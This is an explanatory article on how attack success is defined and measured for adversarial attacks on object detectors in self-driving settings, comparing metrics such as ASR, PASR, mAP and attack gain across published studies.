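# Choosing success criteria for adversarial attacks on object detection in safety-critical settings

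## What does an attack on an object detector do, and how is success usually counted?

An object detector is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a camera image and lists the objects in it, with the location and type of each. An adversarial attack on a detector deliberately changes the image, or the scene in front of the camera, to make this list wrong. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians and traffic signs, so it matters how easily attacks work. The main result reported is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed. Its meaning depends on the success criterion, the rule for deciding whether one attacked object, image, video or drive counts as a success.

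In a hypothetical street scene, a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, a car is driving ahead, and the pavement on the right is empty. After an attack, the detector outputs no box for the pedestrian, a box labelled "truck" around the car, and a box labelled "car" on the empty pavement. A success criterion that counts any error treats all three equally, but their consequences on the road are very different. The pedestrian may get hit. The truck label probably changes little, since a driver keeps clear of cars and trucks alike. The phantom car has no effect where it is, but it could cause an emergency stop if it were a few metres to the left.

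### What the detector outputs

A detector generates far more candidate boxes than it finally reports. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes each candidate by its box (centre, width and height), an objectness score between 0 and 1 for how likely the box is to contain any object, and a probability for each possible class. Many detectors reduce these scores to a single confidence value.

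Two filters then reduce the number of candidate boxes. The confidence threshold removes every box whose confidence is below a value that the system's owner picks (0.70 by default in the Faster R-CNN detector that Chow and colleagues tested). Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates by keeping the most confident box of a class and discarding the other boxes of that class that overlap it by more than a set amount (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*). Some newer designs, such as the transformer-based DETR, skip this second step. The detector outputs the remaining boxes, and there may be many or none.

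The confidence threshold affects how successful an attack seems. Suppose a patch (a printed or pasted pattern designed to make the model err) lowers the confidence on a pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.4. The attack succeeds if the threshold is 0.5, because the detector no longer reports the pedestrian, but fails if the threshold is 0.3. Both values are in normal use. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for "open-vocabulary" detectors, which are not tied to such a list.

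### IoU, precision, recall and mAP

A tester scores the detector's output by comparing it with the ground truth, the boxes that human annotators drew. The standard measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and the usual threshold for a match is 0.5. A predicted box that has the right size but sits a third of its width too far to one side has an IoU of exactly 0.5, because the two boxes share 2/3 of a box and cover 4/3.

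Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolbox for analysing detector errors, lay out the matching step by step. A detection is a true positive if it has the same class as a real object and overlaps it by more than the IoU threshold. Each real object can match only one detection; if several qualify, the one with the highest overlap wins and the others become false positives. A real object with no match is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

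- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
- recall = true positives / number of real objects

Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall over all confidence levels, one class at a time. The tester pools the detections from every test image, sorts them by confidence, and calculates precision and recall after each one. Here is a toy test set with four real pedestrians and five detections.

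| Confidence | Is a pedestrian there? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The tester then smooths the curve by taking, at each level of recall, the best precision found at that recall or any higher one. The survey *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) gives the formula. Precision is then 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, 0.75 for recall between 0.50 and 0.75, and zero beyond that, because the detector never found the fourth pedestrian. AP is the area under this curve, which is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

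Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. Benchmarks that follow COCO, a large public set of labelled photographs, also average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Papers use these terms differently, so it helps to check each paper's definitions. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, use "AP" for the class average at one IoU threshold and reserve "mAP" for the average over several thresholds.

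If an attack on the toy detector removes the most confident pedestrian detection, AP drops from 0.69 to 0.42. If it instead leaves the pedestrian detections unchanged and adds one phantom at a confidence of 0.97, AP drops to 0.48. The drop alone does not show whether the attack hid a pedestrian or added a phantom. The score also cannot be used to judge a single attempt, since, as *Fluently Lying* (2026) points out, mAP is undefined on a single image. That paper counts detections at a confidence threshold of 0.25, a usual default, but computes mAP over every box down to 0.001, as the COCO protocol prescribes. A working detector would discard nearly all of those low-confidence boxes.

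The table also deliberately omits true negatives, because a detector correctly leaves countless possible boxes undrawn. Precision and recall can be calculated without them, as *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) notes. The false positive rate used in medical testing requires them, because it divides false alarms by all the negative cases. Nguyen and colleagues list that rate among their metrics, but it is unclear what a tester would use as the denominator. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which studies attacks on detectors for radar images, uses false positives per image, which avoids the problem.

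### Vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling

The errors in the street scene correspond to the three basic attack effects described in the literature. A vanishing attack makes the detector miss a real object. A fabrication attack makes it output an object that does not exist, and a mislabelling attack makes it assign the wrong class to an object it finds.

This list is not complete. Bolya and colleagues sort detector errors into six types, including a correct label on a badly placed box and a second box on an object already found. Nguyen and colleagues add attacks on speed, in which the attacker creates so many candidate boxes that non-maximum suppression slows down and the output comes late. But most published success rates concern one of the basic three.

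An attack is targeted if the attacker has chosen the outcome, and untargeted if any mistake counts as success. Chow and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful when the detector gives an incorrect result "of any form". They ran the untargeted version of their attack family, TOG, on four photographs. On three, the detector reported false objects and none of the real ones. On the last, a picture of two cats, it reported nothing. All four count equally as successes under this criterion, even though seeing false objects and seeing nothing would create opposite problems for a driver.

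Papers also distinguish targeted from untargeted attacks differently. Nguyen and colleagues call vanishing attacks targeted, with "background" as the target class. *DisPatch* (2025), which proposes a defence against patches, calls a fabrication attack untargeted if the attacker does not care which class the phantom object has. "Targeted" can therefore refer to the effect or to the label, so "targeted ASR" is ambiguous without further explanation.

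Attacks also differ in where the attacker can make changes. A digital attack alters the image's pixels before they reach the model. Chow and colleagues limit each pixel to a change of 0.031 of its range, about 8 steps out of 255, which is hard to see. A physical attack puts something in the world, such as a sticker on a sign or a pattern on a shirt, and it has to keep working after printing and as distance, viewing angle and light change. Physical tests also need to account for objects that the detector would miss in a difficult view even without a patch, so *AdvScene* (2026) reports the raw success rate under each viewing condition and, separately, the additional failures that the patch causes.

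### Why the rule from image classification does not carry over

Research on adversarial attacks grew up around image classifiers, which give each image a single label. There the success criterion is easy. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar target recognition, writes out the standard "fooling rate":

fooling rate = images classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it / images classified correctly before the attack

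Every image has one true label and one predicted label, and they either agree or they don't. The denominator takes care of itself.

With a detector, each part of that formula requires a decision. A street image may contain a dozen objects, and the detector may output nine boxes or thirty. Evaluators need a rule for matching boxes to objects before they can call a box wrong, and that rule needs an IoU threshold and a confidence threshold. They must also decide whether an image counts as a success after one error, most of them, or all. Phantoms are even harder to score because they match no real object, which leaves no obvious total to divide them by.

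The most direct translation, "the output was right before and is wrong now", hardly works because the output for a busy scene is seldom entirely right to begin with. The two detectors that Nguyen and colleagues used for their main comparison scored mAPs of 58.1% and 52.8% on clean COCO images. Requiring a perfect clean output would exclude much of the test set. Dropping that requirement and counting any error would credit the attacker with the detector's ordinary mistakes.

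### A separate rate for each effect

Chow and colleagues gave each effect its own ASR, which helps because mAP can hide the differences between them. For YOLOv3 on the PASCAL VOC photographs, mAP fell from 83.43% on clean images to 0.32% under their vanishing attack, 0.25% under fabrication, and 2.80% under mislabelling targeted at the class the detector had scored as least likely. These results look similar, but the number of detected boxes, measured on three detectors, fell sharply under vanishing, rose sharply under fabrication, and stayed about the same under mislabelling.

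Their definitions are these, where "clean" means before the attack.

| Effect | What counts as one success | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | An object detected on the clean image that no box on the attacked image covers, at the chosen IoU threshold | All objects detected on clean images |
| Fabrication | A test image on which the detector outputs more boxes after the attack than before | All test images |
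| Mislabelling | An object detected on the clean image that a box on the attacked image still covers, with the label the attacker chose | All objects detected on clean images |

The attack success rate (ASR) is a share of objects for vanishing attacks and a share of images for fabrication attacks, so equal percentages don't imply equal danger or even an equal number of errors. If a detector finds 800 objects in 100 test images before the attack, a vanishing attack that removes 200 of them has an ASR of 25%. A fabrication attack that adds one phantom object to each of 25 images also has an ASR of 25%, and it would still be 25% with a hundred phantoms in each.

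The vanishing and mislabelling rates are based on what the detector found in the clean image, not on the ground truth. This seems right for pedestrians the detector would have missed anyway, since the attack didn't cause those misses. But it also includes the detector's false detections, so an attack that removes one counts as a success even though it improves the output. The vanishing rule ignores labels, so a pedestrian the detector now labels a dog does not count as vanished.

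The fabrication rule is the crudest because it only compares total counts. An attack that removes three real cars and adds two false ones fails because the total falls. *DisPatch* takes a stricter rule from APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches. This rule checks the location of the false detection by requiring at least one wrong box to have a confidence over 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1 with the patch.

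Alongside the mislabelling rate, Chow and colleagues report a misdetection rate, which counts a correctly placed box with any wrong label, not only the one the attacker wanted. When the target was the least likely class, ASR was under 80%, while the misdetection rate for the same attack on the same images was close to 100% on all five detectors. The misdetection rate is the relevant measure if the worry is that a car misses a stop sign because the detector calls it something else, whereas ASR is relevant to whether an attacker can dictate what the car sees.

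Success also depends heavily on whether the effect is to remove, change or add a detection, at least in "black-box" attacks, where the attacker cannot see inside the model. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) counts these three effects separately for such attacks, and nearly every method it tested either failed to change an existing detection or did so less than 3% of the time, which a single pooled figure would hide.

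### How much the published metrics vary

Nguyen and colleagues survey 23 attacks and say that the results reported in the original papers do not allow a fair comparison. The papers test different detectors, and they use full datasets, subsets, or, in at least one case, a private video. Some report standard mAP, while others use their own metric. Some target every class and others only people or signs, and some allow the attacker thousands of tries.

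The same metric name can mean different things in different papers. The survey defines the fooling ratio as the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeded, but notes that each paper must define success. For DPAttack, a patch attack, success means that every box in the image disappears. Work on perturbations that function across many images instead reports a "blind degree", which is either the share of images with at least one detection left or the average number of detections left per image. If an attack hides nine of ten pedestrians at a crossing from the detector, DPAttack's rule scores it as a failure, while Chow and colleagues' rule scores it as nine successes out of ten.

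Nguyen and colleagues ran five open-source attacks under common conditions and measured the percentage drop in mAP. They left out the fooling rate because they judged its definitions too different to compare.

Even then, the survey's results did not match earlier ones. Chow and colleagues had reported that untargeted TOG cut the mAP of a YOLOv3 detector on COCO from 54.16% to 3.52%, a fall of more than 93%. In the survey's test, the same attack on the same type of detector produced a fall of about 60%, despite a slightly larger limit on the change to each pixel. The survey used rewritten code and different pretrained weights, and it warns that its results may differ from the originals for such reasons. The two falls differ by about a third even though the metric is nearly the same. When the success criterion differs too, a reader can learn very little about which attack is stronger by comparing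 success rates from different papers. The survey ends by naming standardized evaluation protocols as a priority.

Papers since then have not converged on one way to count success. Some count objects. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026), which studies vehicles that share sensor data, measures the share of objects detected without the attack that are missed under it. *AdvMTO* (2026) places a simulated traffic cone ahead of the car and counts a success when no cone detection within one metre of it scores 0.3 or more. It includes only placements where all three test detectors detected the unaltered cone, which left 181 of 450.

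Others count images or video frames. *DETOUR* (2026) studies backdoors, which an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. Its mislabelling attack counts as a success if the detector gives at least one box in the image the attacker's chosen class, but its disappearance attack counts only if the detector finds none of the targeted objects. *CIS-BA* (2025) also studies backdoors and measures the share of video frames in which the detector misses or mislabels the person.

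Some papers don't define success for a single attack attempt. *ARMOR* (2026), a defence for aerial images, tracks the detector's average confidence on real objects. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) uses mAP as its main measure, although *BadDet+* (2026) found that a backdoor attack reduced mAP to 3.75% while making only 44% of the objects vanish.

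Some work is moving towards common practice. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on pedestrian detection, using the same settings throughout, and reports both AP and ASR. *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for the HEART test library, recommends mAP plus separate measures for hallucinated, missing and misclassified objects. These measures would at least distinguish the errors in the street scene, though they don't show how serious each error is.

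### From the detector to the brakes

All of these measures evaluate only the detector's list of boxes. In a vehicle, that list goes to a tracker, which matches boxes that belong to the same object across successive frames and estimates how the object is moving. The tracker typically requires several consistent detections before it accepts a new object, and it keeps a known object for a while after the detections stop. Many vehicles also merge the camera's results with radar or lidar (laser ranging) around this stage. A planner then predicts where the tracked objects will go and chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Component-level tests measure only the detector's output, while system-level tests measure what the whole vehicle does, so their results can differ. If a pedestrian is missing from a single frame, the tracker may fill the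 gap, so that the pedestrian never disappears from the planner's input. However, a phantom car that persists for a second in the vehicle's lane may well make the vehicle brake.

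## How much do the rules for matching and counting boxes change the success rate?

Two testers can run the same patch on the same images and report success rates that differ by tens of percentage points because they chose different thresholds, reference boxes or units to count.

### Overlap and confidence thresholds

Raising the IoU threshold makes a vanishing attack look stronger. If the detector's only box on a pedestrian after an attack covers the top 40% of the true box and nothing outside it, the IoU is 0.40. The attack then counts as a success at the usual threshold of 0.5 but as a failure at 0.3. Raising the threshold makes a mislabelling attack look weaker, because that attack needs a wrongly labelled box to match the object, and fewer boxes match at a higher threshold.

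In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022) set the matching threshold at 0.3 for mislabelling attacks on photographs with two to six objects. They picked one victim object per image and counted a success if the detector reported an object with the attacker's label at that location. They avoided mAP because it covers every object in the image. They also used only target labels that were absent from the original image, so that an object already in the scene couldn't be counted as a success.

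This rule is narrow. In one example from Cai and colleagues, the attacker wants the detector to label a cow as a sofa. A standard attack left the detector reporting nothing near the cow, which they counted as a failure, though a vanishing criterion would have counted it as a success. Their own method got the sofa label by also making the detector label a person and a second cow as chairs, which makes a sofa label more likely. The success rate doesn't count those extra errors either.

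The confidence threshold interacts with the IoU threshold. Suppose a patch leaves two candidate boxes on a pedestrian. One surrounds the whole body, with an IoU of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.35. The other surrounds the upper body, with an IoU of 0.40 and a confidence of 0.55. Non-maximum suppression keeps both because they overlap each other too little.

| Confidence threshold | Boxes reported | Vanished at IoU 0.5? | Vanished at IoU 0.3? |
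|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Whole body and upper body | No | No |
| 0.5 | Upper body only | Yes | No |
| 0.7 | None | Yes | Yes |

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the outcome in the middle row as common in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. Most patch attacks are designed only to lower the detector's confidence. Once a well-placed box drops below the confidence threshold, a badly placed box with moderate confidence may replace it. The attack then scores well on the usual measures even though the detector still marks part of the person.

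### The Practical Attack Success Rate

Cao and colleagues think mAP and ASR exaggerate the danger in two situations. In the first, the patch breaks a single box into several fragments. For example, one box might cover a pedestrian's head and shoulders, which make up 30% of the true box, and another might cover the legs, which make up 45%. Neither reaches an IoU of 0.5, so both count as false positives and the pedestrian counts as a false negative. If nobody else is in the image, precision and recall both drop from 1 to 0, although the two boxes together cover three quarters of the true box. In the second situation, the detector outputs a single box that is too small to match. Cao and colleagues show photographs in which a patch cuts mAP to nearly zero without leaving anyone completely undetected.

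ASR avoids part of this problem because it ignores surplus boxes. Cao and colleagues define it as 1 minus the fraction of reference objects that are still correctly detected. But a correct detection requires an IoU of 0.5, so the pedestrian detected in fragments counts as a success for the attacker.

Their alternative is the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR), which they calculate in three steps:

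- A pedestrian is hidden if the IoU between the pedestrian's reference box and every predicted box is exactly 0.
- An image is a success if at least one pedestrian in it is hidden.
- PASR = successful images / images in which the detector found at least one person before the attack.

The first step is stricter than ASR because any overlap, however small, makes the attack fail. The second step is more lenient because one hidden pedestrian is enough for the whole image to count as a success. The patch is pasted onto every detected person, so an image with many people gives the attacker many chances.

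The two changes can move the success rate in opposite directions. For example, suppose an attack on ten images with four pedestrians each leaves 12 of the 40 pedestrians without a matching box, so ASR is 30%. Six of those 12 still have a fragment on them, and no box touches the other six. If the six hidden pedestrians are in six different images, PASR is 60%. If they are all in two images, PASR is 20%, even though the detector has missed the same number of people.

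### What happens to the published rates

Cao and colleagues used all three measures to compare their own method for training patches, P3A, with an existing one, T-SEA, which trains a patch on one detector so that it also works on others. They trained each patch on one of eight detectors, using photographs from the INRIA pedestrian dataset, and tested it on all eight. The table gives results for three of the 64 pairings of training and test detector, averaged over eight other datasets, seven of them recorded from cars. The detectors are versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, and "tiny" marks the smaller models.

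| Trained on → tested on | Patch | mAP left after attack | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 → YOLO v3 | T-SEA | 32.22% | 52.28% | 36.16% |
| | P3A | 16.45% | 67.40% | 50.24% |
| YOLO v5 → YOLO v4-tiny | T-SEA | 62.11% | 37.68% | 41.44% |
| | P3A | 44.18% | 53.12% | 53.92% |
| YOLO v3-tiny → YOLO v3-tiny | T-SEA | 10.83% | 85.28% | 80.09% |
| | P3A | 3.21% | 92.09% | 75.34% |

PASR was designed to correct an overestimate in ASR, but for T-SEA it is higher than ASR in 35 of the 64 pairings of training and test detectors. When the patch is trained on YOLO v2 and tested on YOLO v3, PASR is 16 points below ASR, which fits the argument that ASR exaggerates, but when it is trained on YOLO v5 and tested on YOLO v4-tiny, PASR is almost 4 points higher.

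PASR both applies a stricter overlap rule and counts images, so the tables can't show how much each change contributes to each difference. The share of individual pedestrians whom no box touches would separate the two effects, but Cao and colleagues don't report it.

The choice of measure can also change which attack looks stronger. In the last pairing, P3A scores 7 points higher than the other attack on ASR but 5 points lower on PASR. A likely reason is that P3A leaves more people detected in separate parts. Cao and colleagues find such cases, with one box on the head and another over the patch and lower body, and suggest that the patch may have come to resemble a head.

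Such reversals between T-SEA and P3A are uncommon on the main test sets, where the same attack scores higher on both ASR and PASR in 62 of the 64 pairings. Reversals occur in 5 of 16 comparisons on INRIA and COCO, two sets of everyday photographs, where the results are averages over seven detectors that the attacker had not trained on. The largest is on INRIA with patches trained on YOLO v4, where P3A has a higher ASR than T-SEA (54.59% versus 41.42%) but a lower PASR (17.36% versus 23.27%).

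Comparisons with older patches give even larger reversals. On YOLO v3, AdvTshirt, a pattern meant to be worn on a shirt, has an ASR of 32.57%, far below T-SEA's 52.28%, but its PASR is slightly higher, at 39.76% against 36.16%. Both patches were trained on YOLO v2, so the training detector doesn't explain the difference in ranking.

The gap between ASR and PASR also depends on the dataset. For the T-SEA patch trained on YOLO v2, ASR exceeds PASR by 29 points on INRIA (53.42% against 24.51%) but by only 4 on average over the seven driving datasets (40.04% against 35.94%). People tend to fill more of the picture in INRIA, which may leave more room for fragments, though Cao and colleagues don't test this explanation. Because the gap varies this much, no fixed correction can convert an ASR into a PASR.

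P3A also beats T-SEA on ordinary ASR in 63 of the 64 pairings, so its advantage doesn't depend on the new criterion, PASR. This matters because the same researchers designed both P3A and PASR. They trained P3A with PASR in mind, by reducing the product of a box's confidence and its overlap with the largest person in the image.

### Does a partial box make a car stop?

PASR counts a pedestrian as safe if any box overlaps them. Cao and colleagues argue that a car would slow down or stop for a "smaller" pedestrian, and that even a slight overlap gives the system a warning. They did not test this in driving.

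In a road test, someone stood still with a patch printed on A4 paper on their chest, facing a car that approached from 20 metres at about 7 km/h. The researchers filmed the approach from inside the car with a phone at 30 frames per second, then ran detectors on the video. The longest stretch in which the detector missed the person completely was 69 frames (2.3 seconds) with P3A, and between 5 and 12 frames with three older patches. This is evidence that a printed patch can hide someone completely at close range. The test didn't measure how a car reacts to a partial box, because no detector was connected to the brakes.

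A partial box may not always be enough. A system that estimates distance from the height of a box, or from where its lower edge meets the road, could place a pedestrian too far away if the box covers only the upper body. Partial boxes that jump around between frames could also fail to give a tracker the several consistent detections it needs. But a stable box around the torso may well be enough to trigger braking. Whether a partial box is enough probably depends on the vehicle, but PASR assumes that it is for all of them.

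Cao and colleagues also appeal to regulation, including the US rule on automatic emergency braking, FMVSS No. 127, which they say requires a 100% pass rate. That supports treating a single missed pedestrian as serious. But a braking test measures what the car does, so we can't infer from a strict pass mark how much of a pedestrian the detector has to find.

A second problem is that, in crowds, a box around one person can count as detecting another. Suppose a child stands in front of an adult, the patch hides the child, and the detector still draws a box around the adult. The adult's box overlaps the child's, so the child counts as detected. This makes some sense if they are crossing together, because a car that brakes for the adult also avoids hitting the child. But boxes can overlap in a flat image even when the people are many metres apart, and counting the child as detected makes much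 less sense if the child is in the road and the adult is on the far pavement.

It is also unclear whether the touching box must be labelled "person". The formula refers to all of the detector's predicted boxes. Under a literal reading, the attack fails if there is a box around a parked car behind the pedestrian, or if a perfectly placed box labels the pedestrian a bench. Both cases become successes if the software keeps only boxes labelled "person". Cars and pedestrians often overlap in street scenes, so the two readings could give quite different rates, and anyone using PASR should say which one they used.

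Papers should state their confidence threshold for a similar reason, but Cao and colleagues don't give theirs. Lowering the threshold lets through more stray boxes. Under PASR, any stray box that touches the pedestrian turns a success into a failure, whereas under ASR it does so only if it fits the pedestrian well.

Finally, they defend the image-level rule by pointing to critical pedestrians, those close to the vehicle or in its path. But the formula doesn't distinguish these from other pedestrians, so missing a person on a distant pavement counts as much as missing one directly in front of the vehicle.

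### Any object, every object or a run of frames

PASR counts an attack on an image as successful if it hides at least one pedestrian. Other image-level criteria require it to hide all of them, and the difference in success rate grows quickly with the number of people. If an attack hides each pedestrian independently with a probability of 20%, it hides at least one of four in 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of images, and all four in 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. In practice, people in the same image share the same lighting and are often at similar distances, so their detections tend to fail together, which brings both figures closer to 20%.

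*DETOUR*, the backdoor study, uses both kinds of rule. A mislabelling attack needs only one mislabelled box to succeed, but a disappearance attack must hide every object of the chosen class. The study's formulas also require the mislabelled box to reach the IoU threshold with a real object, and they count an object as hidden only if every predicted box's overlap with it is below that threshold.

For example, an image might show three pedestrians, A, B and C, standing well apart. The attacker's target label is "bottle". After the attack, A has no box, B has a well-placed box labelled "bottle", and C has a correct box.

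| Success criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| ASR as Cao and colleagues define it | 2 of 3 pedestrians, because A and B both lack a correct detection |
| PASR | Success, because no box touches A |
| *DETOUR*, mislabelling as "bottle" | Success, because of B |
| *DETOUR*, disappearance of all people | Failure, because boxes still cover B and C |
| Cai and colleagues, with A as the victim | Failure, because A has no "bottle" box |

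A driver would care mainly about A. Yet the attack fails under the criterion meant for disappearance attacks, and succeeds under the mislabelling criterion because of a different person. Like Chow and colleagues' vanishing rule, the disappearance formula ignores labels, so calling B a bottle counts as finding B.

*DETOUR* is also inconsistent about the unit. One appendix describes ASR as a percentage of objects, while the formulas in another divide by the number of images. In the example, the ASR for mislabelling is 33% under the first definition and 100% under the second.

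For video, a tester can also choose whether to report the share of frames in which the attack works or the longest unbroken run of them, as Cao and colleagues did on the road. If the detector misses a pedestrian in every other frame for four seconds, the attack succeeds in half of the frames, but its longest run is a single frame. If the misses are consecutive, the share is the same but the run lasts two seconds. A tracker can bridge single-frame gaps much more easily than a two-second gap.

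### Failures that the patch did not cause

Like Chow and colleagues, Cao and colleagues use the detector's output on the clean image as the reference, not human annotations. The failure rate without a patch is then always zero, because the tester compares the clean output with itself.

That still doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial pattern, because anything placed on a person covers part of them. Cao and colleagues found that patches of random noise had a PASR of 16% to 23%, depending on the detector. Some published attacks barely exceed this. On YOLO v4, AdvPatch, an early patch for hiding people, has a PASR of 19.47%, compared with 18.22% for random noise.

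The size of this correction depends on the success criterion. Against the Faster R-CNN detector, the T-SEA patch trained on YOLO v2 has an ASR of 32.41%, compared with 17.04% for random noise, so the pattern adds about 15 points. Its PASR is 26.03%, compared with 23.07% for noise, so the pattern adds only about 3 points. Without the noise baseline, a reader could wrongly credit the pattern with hiding someone in a quarter of all images.

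*AdvScene* makes a correction of this kind part of the measure. It tests each view of a scene with and without the patch and calculates

attack gain = failure rate with the patch − failure rate without it

Subtracting the miss rate without a patch matters most in views where the detector often misses the object anyway. Suppose a detector misses a nearby stop sign in 5% of views without a patch and 45% with one, and misses a distant sign in 60% without and 70% with. The attack gain is 40 percentage points for the nearby sign and only 10 for the distant one, so the patch has a larger effect up close, even though the raw success rate is higher at a distance.

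*AdvScene* uses the gain for disappearance attacks and for untargeted attacks on classifiers, where ordinary errors look the same as successes. It reports the raw rate when the attacker wants one particular label, because a difficult view is much less likely to produce that label by chance.

Attack gain can't exceed 40 points at the distant sign, because the detector already fails in 60% of views without a patch. A low gain there therefore doesn't mean the sign is safe. The gain also includes the effect of covering part of the sign, which a test with a random patch would measure. A thorough test would run each view three times, with no patch, with a random patch and with the adversarial patch.

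### Why one figure for all viewpoints can mislead

A patch can work well from one angle and fail from another, so the average success rate depends on which views the tester included. *AdvScene* builds a three-dimensional model of a real scene from photographs, attaches the patch to an object in the model, and renders it from many positions. To check the renderings, the researchers photographed printed patches on seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. They compared the renderings and photographs with images made by a common shortcut, warping the flat patch and pasting it onto an image.

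This check used an image classifier and counted an attack as successful when the classifier output the attacker's chosen label. The percentages therefore don't carry over to object detectors, but they show how much a pooled rate can hide.

| Distance | Angle from head-on | Printed patch | *AdvScene* rendering | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
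| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All views | | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The printed patch worked in 45% of all photographs, but few individual conditions had a success rate near that average, and the rates ranged from almost zero to two thirds. A tester who photographed the objects only head-on and within 3 metres would have reported about 60%, and one who stayed further away would have reported less than 25%.

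Pooling also hides errors in the test method. Over all views, the pasted patch's success rate was within 7 points of the printed patch's, but at close range and a steep angle it was 60%, while the printed patch almost never worked. Errors in other conditions were mostly in the opposite direction and cancelled much of this out. Errors also partly cancel in *AdvScene*. Its overall rate is within 1 point of the printed patch's, but its rate at 3 metres or more is about 15 to 17 points too high, so its larger experiments concentrate on near and medium distances.

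Those experiments include disappearance attacks on two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, in 59 scenes centred on a single object and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. Each scene has 2,457 rendered views. The attack gain was generally highest near the view the attacker had designed the patch for, and it fell as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes it fell asymmetrically, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side, so the sign becomes more oblique when the camera moves one way but not the other. The two detectors were also vulnerable from different positions, so a test from a single viewpoint could rate them as equally robust when one is much easier to fool from elsewhere on the road.

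## Is a wrong label worse when it is further from the true one?

Most of the criteria described so far treat all wrong labels alike. Chow and colleagues' misdetection rate, for example, counts one error whether the detector labels a car as a truck or a pedestrian as a bench. Semantic distance measures how far the wrong label is from the true one in meaning, usually on a tree of classes. A tester can then count only the distant errors as successes for the attacker, or report the average distance of the errors.

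### Three measures on a class tree

This small tree, made up for illustration, covers a few road users and signs:

- Traffic scene
  - Road user
    - Person: pedestrian, cyclist
    - Motor vehicle: car, bus, truck
  - Sign
    - Priority sign: stop, give way
    - Speed limit: 30 km/h, 80 km/h

The usual measure of distance between two classes is the height of their lowest common ancestor, the smallest group that contains both. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) defines a group's height as the number of steps down to its furthest class. Car and truck are 1 apart because their lowest common ancestor, "motor vehicle", has a height of 1. Car and pedestrian meet at "road user" and are 2 apart. Car and stop sign are 3 apart, which is the height of the whole tree.

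Wu-Palmer similarity runs the other way, with higher values for closer classes:

similarity = 2 × depth of the lowest common ancestor / (depth of class A + depth of class B)

Depth counts levels from the top of the tree, with the top at 1. Every class in the example has depth 4 and "motor vehicle" has depth 3, so the similarity of car and truck is (2 × 3) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) uses this similarity as a success criterion, counting damage only when it falls below a chosen threshold.

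The coarsest measure checks only whether the wrong label lies outside the true label's parent class.

| True label → predicted label | Height of common ancestor | Wu-Palmer similarity | Leaves the parent class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car → truck | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| Stop → give way | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| 30 km/h → 80 km/h | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| Pedestrian → car | 2 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Stop → 80 km/h | 2 | 0.50 | Yes |
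| Pedestrian → stop sign | 3 | 0.25 | Yes |

Height and similarity rank these errors identically because all the classes are at the same depth. Real trees are less regular, and small decisions about how to draw them can change the scores. If someone splits "truck" into "pickup" and "lorry", the height of "motor vehicle" rises from 1 to 2, so mistaking a car for a bus counts as a worse error, although the Wu-Palmer similarity of car and bus stays at 0.75. The result of the parent test depends on which level the tester picks. Calling a pedestrian a car is a serious error if the parents are "person" and "motor vehicle", but it doesn't count at all if both classes have the parent "road user".

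Average heights are also hard to interpret. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, advise reading heights as logarithms, because the number of classes in a group grows exponentially with its height. In a tree where every group splits in two, groups at heights 1, 2 and 3 contain 2, 4 and 8 classes. An average height of 2 could come from two medium errors at height 2, or from a trivial error at height 1 and a severe one at height 3.

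### Where ordinary attacks land

The creators of ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into classes, proposed this kind of measure when they built it. They took the classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, so they already had a tree. The organisers of the ImageNet competition later dropped the measure because it ranked the systems in the same order as plain error counts. Bertinetto and colleagues revived it after noticing that newer networks made far fewer mistakes than older ones, but that their mistakes were about as severe.

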